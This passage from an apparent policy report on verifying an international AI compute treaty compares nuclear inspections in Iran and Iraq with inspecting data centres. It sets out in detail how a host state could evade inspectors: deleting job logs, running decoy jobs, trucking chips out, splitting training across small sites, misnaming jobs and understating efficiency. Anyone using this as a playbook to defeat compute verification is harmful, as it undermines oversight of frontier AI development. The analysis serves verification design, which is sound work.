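Satellites were more useful in Iran because workers there had to move earth. Satellite images of the paper mill would not show operators deleting files. They might show a lorry at the loading bay, but only if a satellite passed at the right moment. With two pictures a day and a lorry that stays for two hours, the chance is about one in six, even if cloud and darkness are no obstacle. Infrared images might show the building cooling after the operators shut down the chips, but the building would stay warm if they ran a harmless job instead.

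Interviews worked best at Kalaye, although the officials there did not tell the truth at first. IAEA centrifuge experts questioned them in June 2003, before inspectors had taken any samples at the workshop. The experts concluded that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz using only published information and computer simulations, without testing with uranium gas. Their expertise let them reject the cover story without finding anyone willing to contradict it, and the IAEA's August report includes their judgment.

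An engineer who knows AI clusters could do the same at the mill. If the operators claimed that the chips had been idle since January, the engineer could ask why they had replaced 40 failed ones in March. Staff will also still remember what happened after a three-day notice period, though the host can coach them or send the best witnesses on holiday. Inspectors should therefore question people separately and ask who is absent. In the warehouse, they could have asked the staff when the boxes arrived and who had opened them since.

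### Records that the host cannot delete

Iran repainted the workshop at Kalaye, but information from a foreign government and a shortfall in Iran's uranium gas helped expose what it had done there. Iran had imported about 1,000 kg of the gas in 1991 without reporting it. It acknowledged the import only after the supplier, which the Los Angeles Times identified as China, confirmed the transfer to the IAEA. Inspectors then examined the containers and found 1.9 kg missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

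Old satellite images were also useful at Parchin, because Iran could not alter or remove them. In October 2015, three years after the clean-up there, Iran disputed the IAEA's evidence with an aerial photograph of its own. The IAEA then obtained more images from several sources, which supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at the site in the summer of 2000.

The power company's records may be the most useful outside evidence about an AI site. Hourly meter readings from the mill would show about 10 MW of steady use from 22 February. If the operators stopped the run when the notice arrived at noon on 26 March, demand would drop within the hour, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence. But if they immediately started a harmless job in its place, the readings might show no change.

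The host state may also own the power company and alter the readings. It would have to make the same changes in the meter data, the bills and the grid operator's records, which would involve more people who might talk. Records held abroad are harder for it to alter. A foreign manufacturer could confirm that it had delivered a transformer or 1,250 servers, and inspectors could use its list of chip serial numbers to work out how many were missing. But the false documents in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived the manufacturer too, so its customer records would have listed the wrong country.

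At declared sites, an agreement could have the operator's computers send an encrypted copy of the job log to a vault abroad every hour, so that deleting the original would achieve little. The host would need assurance that nobody could read the copy without an agreed reason. It would be more private to send only a digital fingerprint of the log, like the one Baker and colleagues propose for declarations. If anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. But inspectors can't reconstruct a deleted log from its fingerprint, so they would know that someone had destroyed it but not what it contained. Neither method would detect entries that were false from the start.

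People who hide evidence sometimes create new records, as when cameras filmed Sun with the hair dryer. Data centers usually have many cameras and a door system that logs every badge, and a security contractor may store that data elsewhere. Inspectors could routinely ask for the recordings from the notice period. The operators might have erased those too, but they would have had to remember every copy.

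## How quickly could the chips themselves be moved?

Ten people could probably clear 1,000 H100s out of a building in under a day and fit them into one lorry. Clearing 100,000 would take hundreds of people and about a hundred lorries. Both would take far longer than deleting a job log, which an operator can do in seconds. The chips would also be useless until they had power, cooling and fast cabling somewhere else. Nobody appears to have published a measured time for emptying an AI data center, so the removal times below are calculated from published weights and assumed labour.

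### What there is to carry

Nvidia's own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, weighs up to 130 kg, or 170 kg in its packaging, and draws at most 10.2 kW, according to Nvidia (2023). It is about the size of a large suitcase. Fans cool it, and the room has to stay between 5 and 30°C.

Newer chips come in liquid-cooled racks. The GB300 NVL72, one such rack, has 72 chips in 18 *compute trays*, thin drawers of four chips each. Lenovo, which sells a version, lists 29 kg for a compute tray and 17 kg for each of the nine switch trays that connect the chips. Together the trays weigh 675 kg. *GB300 NVL72*, from the vendor RDP, puts the full rack at 1.36 tonnes, and *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, from the vendor Introl, gives about 1.5 tonnes for the previous model. So about half the weight is frame, power supplies and pipes, which someone in a hurry might leave behind.

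| | DGX H100 server | GB300 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 8 | 72 |
| H100-equivalents | 8 | About 180 |
| Weight | 130 kg | About 1.4 tonnes |
| Power | Up to 10.2 kW | 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW |
| Cooling | Air | About 90% liquid |

The figure of 180 H100-equivalents comes from dividing the rack's speed by that of one H100. *NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the data-center company QScale, lists the rack at about 180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and one H100 runs at about 10¹⁵.

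### One lorry or a hundred

Suppose one labour-hour is enough to disconnect a server, lift it out and put it on a pallet. A server weighs 130 kg, which is too heavy for one person, so that might be four people working for 15 minutes. Suppose also that a lorry carries 125 servers, or 16 tonnes, and that there are always enough lorries waiting. The paper mill's 10,000 chips are in the middle column.

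| | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 125 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| Weight | 16 tonnes | 163 tonnes | 1,630 tonnes |
| Labour-hours | 125 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| Lorries | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| People at work at any time, to finish in 24 hours | 6 | 53 | 521 |
| People at work at any time, to finish in 5 days | 2 | 11 | 105 |

Ten people would clear the smallest site in 12.5 hours. At the mill, where nobody watched the gate for two days after the notice, about 26 people at a time, working around the clock, could have removed every server before the inspectors arrived. Three shifts a day would require about 80 workers, all of them potential witnesses.

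At the largest site, though, the number of loading docks may limit the speed of the move more than the number of staff. If each lorry takes an hour to load and the site has four docks, 100 lorries need 25 hours, however many people carry servers. The operator would also have to find 100 lorries without anyone asking what they were for.

The labour figure is the weakest part of this calculation. At half an hour per server, ten people would need a little over six hours to remove 1,000 chips. At three hours per server, which might be more realistic if the crew packs each one carefully, they would need 37.5 hours, and clearing the largest site in a day would take about 1,560 people working at once. Weight matters less, because one large lorry could carry 1,000 H100s in either Lenovo's or Nvidia's servers. A Lenovo eight-chip server weighs about 90 kg, according to Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications*,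 which would reduce the load to 11 tonnes. Nvidia's servers would come to 21 tonnes with packaging.

An operator short of transport could take only the boards that hold the chips. According to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a board with eight H100s weighs 24 kg, so 1,000 chips would weigh three tonnes and fit in a few vans. But removing a board takes longer than sliding out a server, and the boards would need new, compatible servers.

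A state may also need to move only some of its chips before inspectors arrive. If it is allowed 50,000 H100s at a declared site and has 51,000, it can pass a count by removing the extra 1,000, which fit in one lorry. Under a limit on chips held, a small excess at a huge site is therefore about as easy to hide as a small secret site.

Current racks are quicker to strip than the older servers. Matching 1,000 H100s takes 400 GB300 chips, which sit in 100 compute trays that together weigh 2.9 tonnes. Each tray slides out, and its coolant pipes have quick-release couplings. If removing a tray takes half a labour-hour, ten people would finish in five hours. Removing 100,000 H100-equivalents would mean taking out 10,000 trays weighing 290 tonnes, in 5,000 labour-hours. That is less than half the labour and under a fifth of the weight for the older servers. Taking complete racks would mean moving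 about 556 of them, weighing 760 tonnes in total.

Nvidia's next design, Vera Rubin, has no cables inside its trays. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reported that a GB300 tray took about 100 minutes to assemble and that the new design makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the time fell from two hours to five minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. These are the manufacturer's claims about building and repairing trays, so they do not mean that a crew could empty a rack 18 times faster. But trays without loose cables have fewer parts that can break in transit.

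### Abu Ghraib and Falluja, June 1991

Nobody is known to have emptied a data center ahead of inspectors, but in June 1991 Iraq moved equipment much heavier than chips while UN inspectors stood outside. After the Gulf War, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear equipment and admit inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission. The first team left in May without proof of a secret programme. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes reconnaissance photographs that showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs near the Tuwaitha research centre as soon as the team had gone. The discs turned out to be magnets for *calutrons*, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic field.

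Inspectors traced the equipment to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. Guards turned them away on 23 and 25 June and let them in on 26 June, after the equipment had gone, according to the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections*. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) records the American delegate saying that evening that Iraqi crews had been removing the equipment throughout, and that at one point the inspectors had to step aside to let heavy moving machinery into the site. Iraq later complained of short notice and of inspections during the Eid holiday, but the British delegate had already said that the holiday had not slowed the removal.

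On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another military camp, at Falluja. The guards refused them entry, and the soldiers ignored the chief inspector's request that nothing leave. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy driving out through a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron equipment, much of it uncovered. Several of the vehicles had stalled in the rush. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air as the team tried to take photographs, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), but the team still managed to take them.

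Despite the pictures, inspectors did not recover the equipment immediately. A high-level UN mission flew to Baghdad, and Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar forwarded its report to the Council in *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991* (1991). Iraq had shown inspectors some equipment at Falluja on 1 and 2 July, but not what they had seen on the trucks. The head of its atomic energy commission still denied that Iraq had ever had an enrichment programme, though Iraq promised that inspectors could stop and search moving vehicles in future. On 7 July, with the Council threatening tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to the programme. The next team recovered parts that the army had scattered and partly destroyed, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Most were buried in the desert. Soldiers had tried to blow some up, but Thorne reports that the magnets were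 too thick.

Iraq needed no more than three days to clear Abu Ghraib, roughly the notice given at the paper mill. It failed at Falluja because the inspectors came without notice and a hundred lorries are hard to miss. The calculation above gives about the same number of lorries for 100,000 H100s, so a few people with a good view of every exit might well catch an operator clearing such a site, but they could easily overlook the single lorry needed to carry 1,000. Two of the later safeguards would also help less with chips. A right to search moving vehicles helps only if inspectors know which vehicle to stop, and a soldier with a hammer could destroy a 24 kg board.

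### Making the chips work again

Servers stored in a warehouse still count toward a limit on chips held, but they can't be used to break a cap on training runs until they are working again. Getting them running again takes much longer than removing them, because the crew has to connect every cable in the right place and then find the faulty ones.

The best-known fast installation was at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which began with 100,000 H100s. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that it and xAI had built the facility and the cluster in 122 days, inside a former factory, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training may have begun before the last rack was in place, so installing the whole cluster could have taken longer than 19 days. In a design guide, Nvidia (2023) promises that smaller clusters of H100 servers can be installed in "weeks". If a host state moved the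 mill's chips to a hall that was ready for them, it would probably have to stop the run for two or three weeks. It could then resume training from a saved copy of the half-trained model. In three weeks at its usual speed, the mill would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three quarters of the compute that the invented treaty allows for a run. An inspection can therefore slow a forbidden project considerably even if the team finds an empty building.

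Finding enough power is easy for a small cluster. At full load, 1,000 H100s need about 1.3 MW, which a medium-sized factory may already have, while 100,000 need about 128 MW. The older H100 servers also fit into ordinary data centers. Many of these supply about 10 kW per rack, roughly enough for one H100 server, so the mill's 1,250 servers could go into spare space in 1,250 racks across several commercial buildings. The servers would be too far apart to train one large model efficiently, but they could still run trained models for users.

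Newer chips are easier to carry out of a building but harder to use in the next one, because very few buildings can accept their liquid-cooled racks. These racks need less electricity for the same computing power, about 75 MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents, but each one needs 135 kW and a supply of cooling water. According to Introl, the previous model has more than 5,000 connections and puts about 1,875 kg on each square metre of floor, while a standard raised floor can take 1,000 kg. The racks also need supporting equipment. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes a standard unit with 16 racks of chips and eight racks of management equipment.

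### Spare halls and containers

A state that expects inspections can prepare the next building in advance. The company QScale, for example, advertises halls that already have pipes for liquid cooling and wiring for high-density power. A government could build similar halls in secret. At Epoch AI's prices, a spare hall for the mill's 10 MW would cost roughly $125 million, without computers or networking.

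Inspectors who find an empty hall may not have found a violation. If a treaty requires states to declare only sites with chips, they don't have to declare a building that has a substation and chillers but no chips. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring states to declare any building that could power and cool more than, say, 1 MW of computers. Many innocent data centers would then have to register, but inspectors who found a suspected site empty would have a list of places to check next.

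The cheapest place to reinstall the servers is usually the original site. The host state could keep them in a warehouse while inspectors search the mill, then bring them back to the cables, chillers and substation it had left in place. Inspectors could make this difficult by leaving cameras or a seal on the transformer for a few months, if the agreement allowed it.

Data centers in shipping containers would shorten the pause in computing. Companies have sold them since the 2000s, and the servers, cabling and much of the cooling stay together during a move. If a 12-metre container held 40 H100 servers, the mill's chips would fill 32 containers, each drawing about 400 kW. Within days, a crew could disconnect the power, water and data lines, lift the containers onto lorries with a crane, and reconnect them at a prepared site, though some connections would probably shake loose on the way.

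But the host state would need 32 lorries instead of ten, each carrying a large steel box with vents and pipe fittings. Inspectors at the gate would spot these much more easily than a board in a van. Containers are therefore most useful to a cheater who gets warning early enough to move them before anyone is watching the exits. Each container would also need a 400 kW power supply at its destination before its chips could run.

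### Many small sites

A cheater could avoid a conspicuous move by spreading the run over many small sites from the start, as Scher and Thiergart fear. This would be less efficient than using one big data center.

The difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, all the chips compare results after every step, and a step may take only a few seconds. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange can involve about 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Waiting that long after every ten-second step would make training impractically slow.

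DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, avoids most of this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends only the total change. The sites average their changes, update their copies and continue. If each step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange changes every 500 steps, a site has 83 minutes to send its 200 gigabytes, and it can keep computing during the transfer. Compression can shrink the transfers much further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing, especially with many sites.

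Developers have shown that this works at a modest scale. A common estimate of the size of a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP, using up to 112 H100s at a time on three continents. Covenant-72B, which contributors trained over the internet and its developers described in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens. That makes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the invented treaty's limit. Google had already trained its much larger Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, but those were enormous sites with Google's own fast network between them. Nobody is known to have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP across dozens of small, hidden sites. A government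 with private fibre links and a few thousand chips at each site would have an easier task than volunteers on the public internet.

If the mill's 10,000 chips were split among 20 buildings, an inspector would find only 500 in each. Each building's 63 servers would weigh about eight tonnes, fit on one lorry, and draw around 0.6 MW, no more than many supermarkets or cold stores. Each site would be too small to need declaring under the hypothetical treaty and would do only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors would have to prove that the 20 buildings were working on the same run.

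Inspectors could learn a lot from even one building if they reached it in time, because DiLoCo, a method for training one model across several sites, keeps a complete copy of the model at each site. They might also notice the building sending out a large burst of data every hour or so. Neither the copy nor the bursts would show how many other sites there were, but the addresses in the network records might, if the operator had not deleted them.

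Very small sites have trouble holding a complete copy of a large model during training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters in the usual way takes about 1.6 terabytes of memory, and 16 H100s have only 1.28 terabytes. This modestly supports a threshold as low as the 16 chips in MIRI's draft. Developers can get around the memory limit by using the servers' ordinary memory or dividing the model between sites, but both would slow the training.

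Inspecting one of the 20 buildings would also warn the operators at the other 19. Six people could clear each building in about 11 hours, so inspectors would need to arrive at all 20 on the same day, with perhaps eight people per team and 160 in total. The operators may not need to clear the buildings at all. Prime Intellect let computers join and leave while its model was training. If the mill's successor worked the same way, its operators could disconnect the inspected building and continue training on the other 95% of their chips.

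## Once inside, can inspectors tell forbidden computing from ordinary computing?

Inspectors who get into a working data center can count its chips in about a day, but they may leave without knowing what the chips have been computing. Forbidden and permitted training runs use much the same arithmetic. Without monitoring equipment installed beforehand, inspectors can watch what the chips are doing now but depend largely on the host's records and staff to learn what the chips did earlier. Researchers have designed better methods, but most need equipment that data centers don't have yet. A government would also have to let foreigners learn something about its most valuable computers.

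### One cluster, four jobs

Imagine that the paper mill's 10,000 H100s do a different job each week. In the first week they train a language model, in the second they run it for users, in the third they simulate the weather, and in the fourth they help an army find tanks in drone footage. Between jobs, the operators load different software but leave the chips and cables as they were.

AI chips are *dual use*, meaning the same chips can do both civilian and military work. An inspector could recognize some jobs by their technical features while they run. Weather simulations, for example, have traditionally used very precise 64-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about 15 times more slowly than the shorter numbers common in AI training. But a model that finds tanks for an army does the same arithmetic as one that finds tractors for a crop insurer, so an inspector would have to see the pictures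 or know who receives the answers to tell them apart.

In his 2026 War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two. They are recognisable industrial installations, but one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

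The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so treating it as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap is a category error. This is a good objection to many rules about how AI is used, but it is weaker against a limit on chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could count chips against a register. Each state would submit a list of its AI chips, apart from small groups that the draft exempts, and update it at least every 90 days. The list would give the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where available. Except in emergencies, moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. If the register listed 10,000 chips and inspectors found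 9,200, the host would have broken the rules whatever the missing 800 were doing, and saying it had thrown them away would be no excuse.

If a site is small or new enough, inspectors can rule out a large training run by counting chips. Suppose reliable delivery records show that 1,000 H100s arrived 30 days ago. Even at top speed in the usual training format, they could have done only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so they can't have completed a 10²⁵ FLOP run on their own. The mill's 10,000 chips could have completed one in that time, so inspectors would need evidence of what those chips actually did.

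### Eighty-four hours at the mill

Nobody appears to have published timings for such a visit. The table gives rough estimates for the mill, assuming eight inspectors working in pairs and a cooperative host.

| Step | Rough time | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | 15 hours | How much computing power the site holds | What the chips did, and whether there are more elsewhere |
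| Examine the network | 2 hours for a sample of 100 cables | Whether the servers could train one model together | Whether they did |
| Measure power | 1 to 2 hours to attach meters | How hard the site is working now | What it is working on, and what it did before |
| Take logs | Hours to copy, days to read | Which jobs the operator recorded | Jobs that the operator deleted or misnamed |
| Rerun declared work | 20 hours on 500 trusted chips for each hour of the original run | Whether a declared job is genuine | Undeclared jobs |
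| Interview 60 staff | 11 hours | Contradictions in the host's account | Anything the staff don't know or agree to hide |

Without the logs and reruns, the remaining work would take about 30 working hours. Eight people could finish it within the 84 hours the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, with time to sleep.

The 15 hours for counting allow two minutes to read the label on each of 1,250 servers, and 20 minutes to open each of 60 servers chosen at random. Labels alone are not enough, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. A short speed test can reveal whether a chip is as fast as its label implies. Inspectors also need to know that they have seen every room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear facility with its declared design to rule out hidden rooms, partly by visiting during construction. At an undeclared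 site, the team would have no agreed plans and would have to measure the building.

Inspectors can tell from the network cables what the servers could do together. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats separate servers as one group if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. A typical H100 training server has eight links of 400 gigabits per second each, which is 128 times as much. A company wouldn't buy such a network to run its email, but weather simulations also need fast links, and serving a very large model may too.

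Inspectors can measure power use immediately with a meter. In training, thousands of chips tend to compute together and then exchange results together, so their power use rises and falls in step. Chips that serve users follow a less regular pattern, but an operator could blur the difference by running pointless arithmetic on waiting chips. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power use is probably difficult when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power patterns of known jobs.

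Power records from before the visit could help inspectors check whether the declared jobs explain all the work a site did. Baker and colleagues examine this method in detail. One weakness is that an operator can understate how efficiently a job ran. Suppose the mill declares a permitted job of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the job takes a little over 17 days. If the operator claims that the chips managed only 24%, the same job appears to take 29 days. The extra 12 days are enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work. Inspectors could assume that every job ran efficiently, but honest operators sometimes run chips inefficiently, for instance to give users faster answers.

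Logs have a similar problem, because the operator names each job, and one called "storm forecast" may have trained a language model. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the claimed work makes sense for the organisation, since a big AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations should arouse suspicion. That would expose an implausible cover story, but probably not AI training run under the name of a cooperating meteorological institute.

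A job that is still running is better evidence than a log. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 1.6 terabytes of memory, while running it takes only about 0.2 terabytes, plus space for users' conversations. Inspectors with access to the memory could look for the extra data that training needs. But the operators have had notice, and a guilty host is unlikely to leave the forbidden job running until inspectors arrive.

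### Running the work again

The most direct check on a declared training run is to repeat part of it. The operator saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors pick a random pair of consecutive copies, repeat the training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and check whether the result is very close to the later one. The two may not match exactly, because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly.

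The team is more likely to catch a forged record if the saved copies are closer together in time. If the mill saved one every hour, each test would repeat 10,000 chip-hours of work, which would take 500 trusted chips 20 hours. The team could complete four tests in 84 hours. If the operator had forged a tenth of the record, four tests would have a 34% chance of catching it. With a copy every six minutes, the same 500 chips could complete 42 tests in that time, and the chance would rise to about 99%.

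But confirming that a declared job was genuine doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. An operator may also be able to invent a convincing record of training that never happened, and Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. The trusted chips also have to be in a place where the host believes nobody will steal its model and the inspectors believe nobody has tampered with the result. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult to arrange. At the mill, inspectors may have nothing to rerun, because nobody has declared any work at a site that officially does not exist.

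Inspectors would need other tests for work that isn't AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could move a weather simulation to ordinary processors, or that inspectors could examine its code or develop a separate test for it. Inspectors can easily check some results without repeating the work. Bitcoin mining, for example, takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can confirm a successful result almost instantly.

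Interviews require no new technology. Inspectors would ask about a narrow list of agreed subjects, so an engineer could discuss how many chips a job used without explaining how the model works. Baker and colleagues expect some people to struggle to tell a shared lie convincingly, but they don't know how often this would expose a violation. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

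### Which methods were ready in 2026?

Counting servers, tracing cables, attaching meters and questioning staff are ordinary skills, though no AI inspectorate has used them against a state trying to cheat. Rerunning work under those conditions and matching power use to declared jobs were still research problems. Baker and colleagues reported that most of the specific technical problems had received little or no work by early 2025. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for one family of monitoring devices, a tiny sum compared with the cost of the chips they would monitor.

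*Confidential computing* was slightly more promising. It uses security features in a chip to run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute had tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But a pilot among willing partners is a much easier test than an inspection of a hostile government, and individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips.

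Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This judgment applies mostly to sites where a government has agreed to install verification equipment, and less to surprise visits to buildings without it.

### Managed access when the computers are the evidence

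Even an innocent host has reasons to restrict a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the host and the inspectors to negotiate what the team may see in each place. The team must start with the least intrusive methods it considers adequate, and it may not collect information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation.

To protect its secrets, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays that show data. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain substances are present. It may also limit how many rooms inspectors can enter, while letting them choose which ones, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. As with departing vehicles, it must try to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion.

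These rules are sensible for a chemical plant, where the main evidence is usually something other than the computers. In a data center, the computers are the evidence, and a host that logged them off could end the job the inspectors had come to see. An AI agreement would have to require the host to leave running jobs alone until both sides had agreed how to examine them.

Letting inspectors choose which rooms to enter transfers more easily to data centers. If a host has 20 closed rooms and lets the team enter any five, the team has a 25% chance of finding forbidden equipment kept in one room, and a 72% chance if the equipment fills four. This protects most of the host's secrets and works fairly well against a big violation, but inspectors will usually miss a small one.

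A cloud company may not know what customers run on the chips they rent. To protect customers' identities, it could show inspectors its billing records with an ID in place of each name. If one customer had used 6,000 chips for four weeks, the inspectors could ask about that customer and leave the others alone. To protect trade secrets, the host could let inspectors read software code under supervision on a computer with no outside connection. For the training runs that their draft allows under supervision, Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building.

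Some rooms may be closed to inspectors, perhaps because they hold classified work. Inspectors could put a meter on the cable that feeds such a room. If the room never draws more than 50 kilowatts, it can't run more than about 40 H100s at full load, which may be reassuring enough. Inspectors would need a better explanation for a draw of 5 megawatts. They would also have to check for a second cable or a generator, and the meter would not detect chips that are switched off.

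### Do lighter rules for military sites shelter violations?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the methods used at a declared site would depend on how likely it is to do AI work and how sensitive it is, and inspectors would get less physical access to military data centers. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement more acceptable, since armed forces may own a lot of computing power unrelated to AI. But they concede that different rules could damage the agreement if members saw them as unfair.

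A more serious objection is that the lighter rules would protect a government that cheated at a military site. Scher and colleagues say that intelligence agencies may find it hard to learn what happens inside military facilities. Outsiders could therefore know least about the sites with the fewest inspectors. Automated monitoring is supposed to make up for this, but it relies on the methods that were least ready in 2026.

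Under the draft, if the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance about a site, the AI chips there must stay off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they are off. Applied strictly, this rule would close the loophole, but an army would have to switch off its computers because foreigners can't monitor them well enough. The American or Chinese government could also veto the technical body's decision.

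Another option is to allow only a few chips at sensitive sites, but the number would have to be very low. If a country with a million H100s could keep 2% of them under the lighter rules, those 20,000 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about two weeks. They could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run in a day and a half. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would let inspectors count servers without going near secrets such as missile plans, but this does not help when the sensitive work is the AI itself.

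### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

Daley thinks this conflict is self-reinforcing. To check the size of one training run, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their workload and the traffic between them. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites support its security services. If the country withholds them, opponents of an agreement can exploit the doubts that remain. Better AI helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them work out secrets from the same data. They can store the data and analyse it again with future systems, so the host can't know how much it has revealed.

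Daley's remedy is *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it a conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes a detailed system for telling forbidden computing from ordinary computing. Network taps would copy the traffic between a data center's servers and turn it into digital fingerprints. Inspectors would receive the fingerprints, while the operator kept the underlying data. Later, the inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into isolated computers at the site. Those computers would check the data against the fingerprints,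 repeat the original computation and release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on, such as yes or no. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because separate machines would do the same calculations and compare results.

A yes-or-no answer protects the most valuable secret, the model itself, very well because it carries at most one *bit*, the smallest unit of information. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 6.4 trillion bits, so leaking all of it at 1,000 answers a day would take more than 17 million years.

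A yes-or-no system protects smaller secrets less well. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range can narrow the size of a training run to 1/1,024 of the original range. If inspectors ask every day whether a laboratory trained anything large, after a year they will know which days it did. Daley warns about this kind of inference from a series of harmless reports. The two sides could fix the questions in advance and ask them only once a quarter, but the mill's 29-day run could then finish two months before anyone asked about it. The system makes Daley's trade-off much milder but doesn't remove it.

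The trade-off becomes harsher when a check fails. Cankaya points out that a failure may mean cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the testing software, and the result doesn't show which. He expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it checked two million a day and one in a million failed by accident, there would be about 730 false alarms a year. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a procedure for disclosing more and more until they can tell an error from a violation. This seems unavoidable, but it means an honest host would sometimes have to reveal secrets because of a faulty chip.

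Cankaya hopes to build the system from existing components for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. His design is a draft for experts to criticise before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The system needs taps that were in place while the work was running. The mill has none, so inspectors there would have no fingerprints to check and would have to ask for access to the logs, the code and the staff. A government that accepts such equipment at its declared sites might have to reveal less when foreign inspectors come there to investigate a suspicion.

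## How short must the delay be, and what if the host refuses?

Inspectors who arrive after a forbidden training run has ended may never be able to prove that it happened, so their practical deadline is the end of the run. A run that reaches a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29 days at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents and about three days at one with 10,000. A government that refuses entry can delay inspectors past either deadline. Nuclear inspectors have written goals for how soon they should detect cheating, but North Korea still kept them out of two suspicious sites in 1993.

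### How the IAEA decides what is soon enough

The IAEA bases its detection target on the time a state would need to make a bomb. It defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. *Conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA held that inspectors should detect a *diversion*, the removal of material by a state from its declared use, in about the conversion time.

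| Material the state diverts | Conversion time | IAEA's goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has finished the rest of the bomb. The IAEA kept the same times in its 2022 glossary. For metal, though, the one-month detection goal is about three times as long as the conversion time, probably because weekly inspections would be expensive and unpopular. Inspectors may also fail to detect a diversion within the goal. When they check a plant's accounts, they plan for a 90% chance of noticing a diversion at the "high" level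 of effort and only 20% at the "low" one.

These goals determine how often inspectors visit declared plants. They don't set a deadline for finding a secret one.

### The same calculation for AI chips

For AI, the nearest thing to conversion time is the time a site's chips need to reach the forbidden amount of computing:

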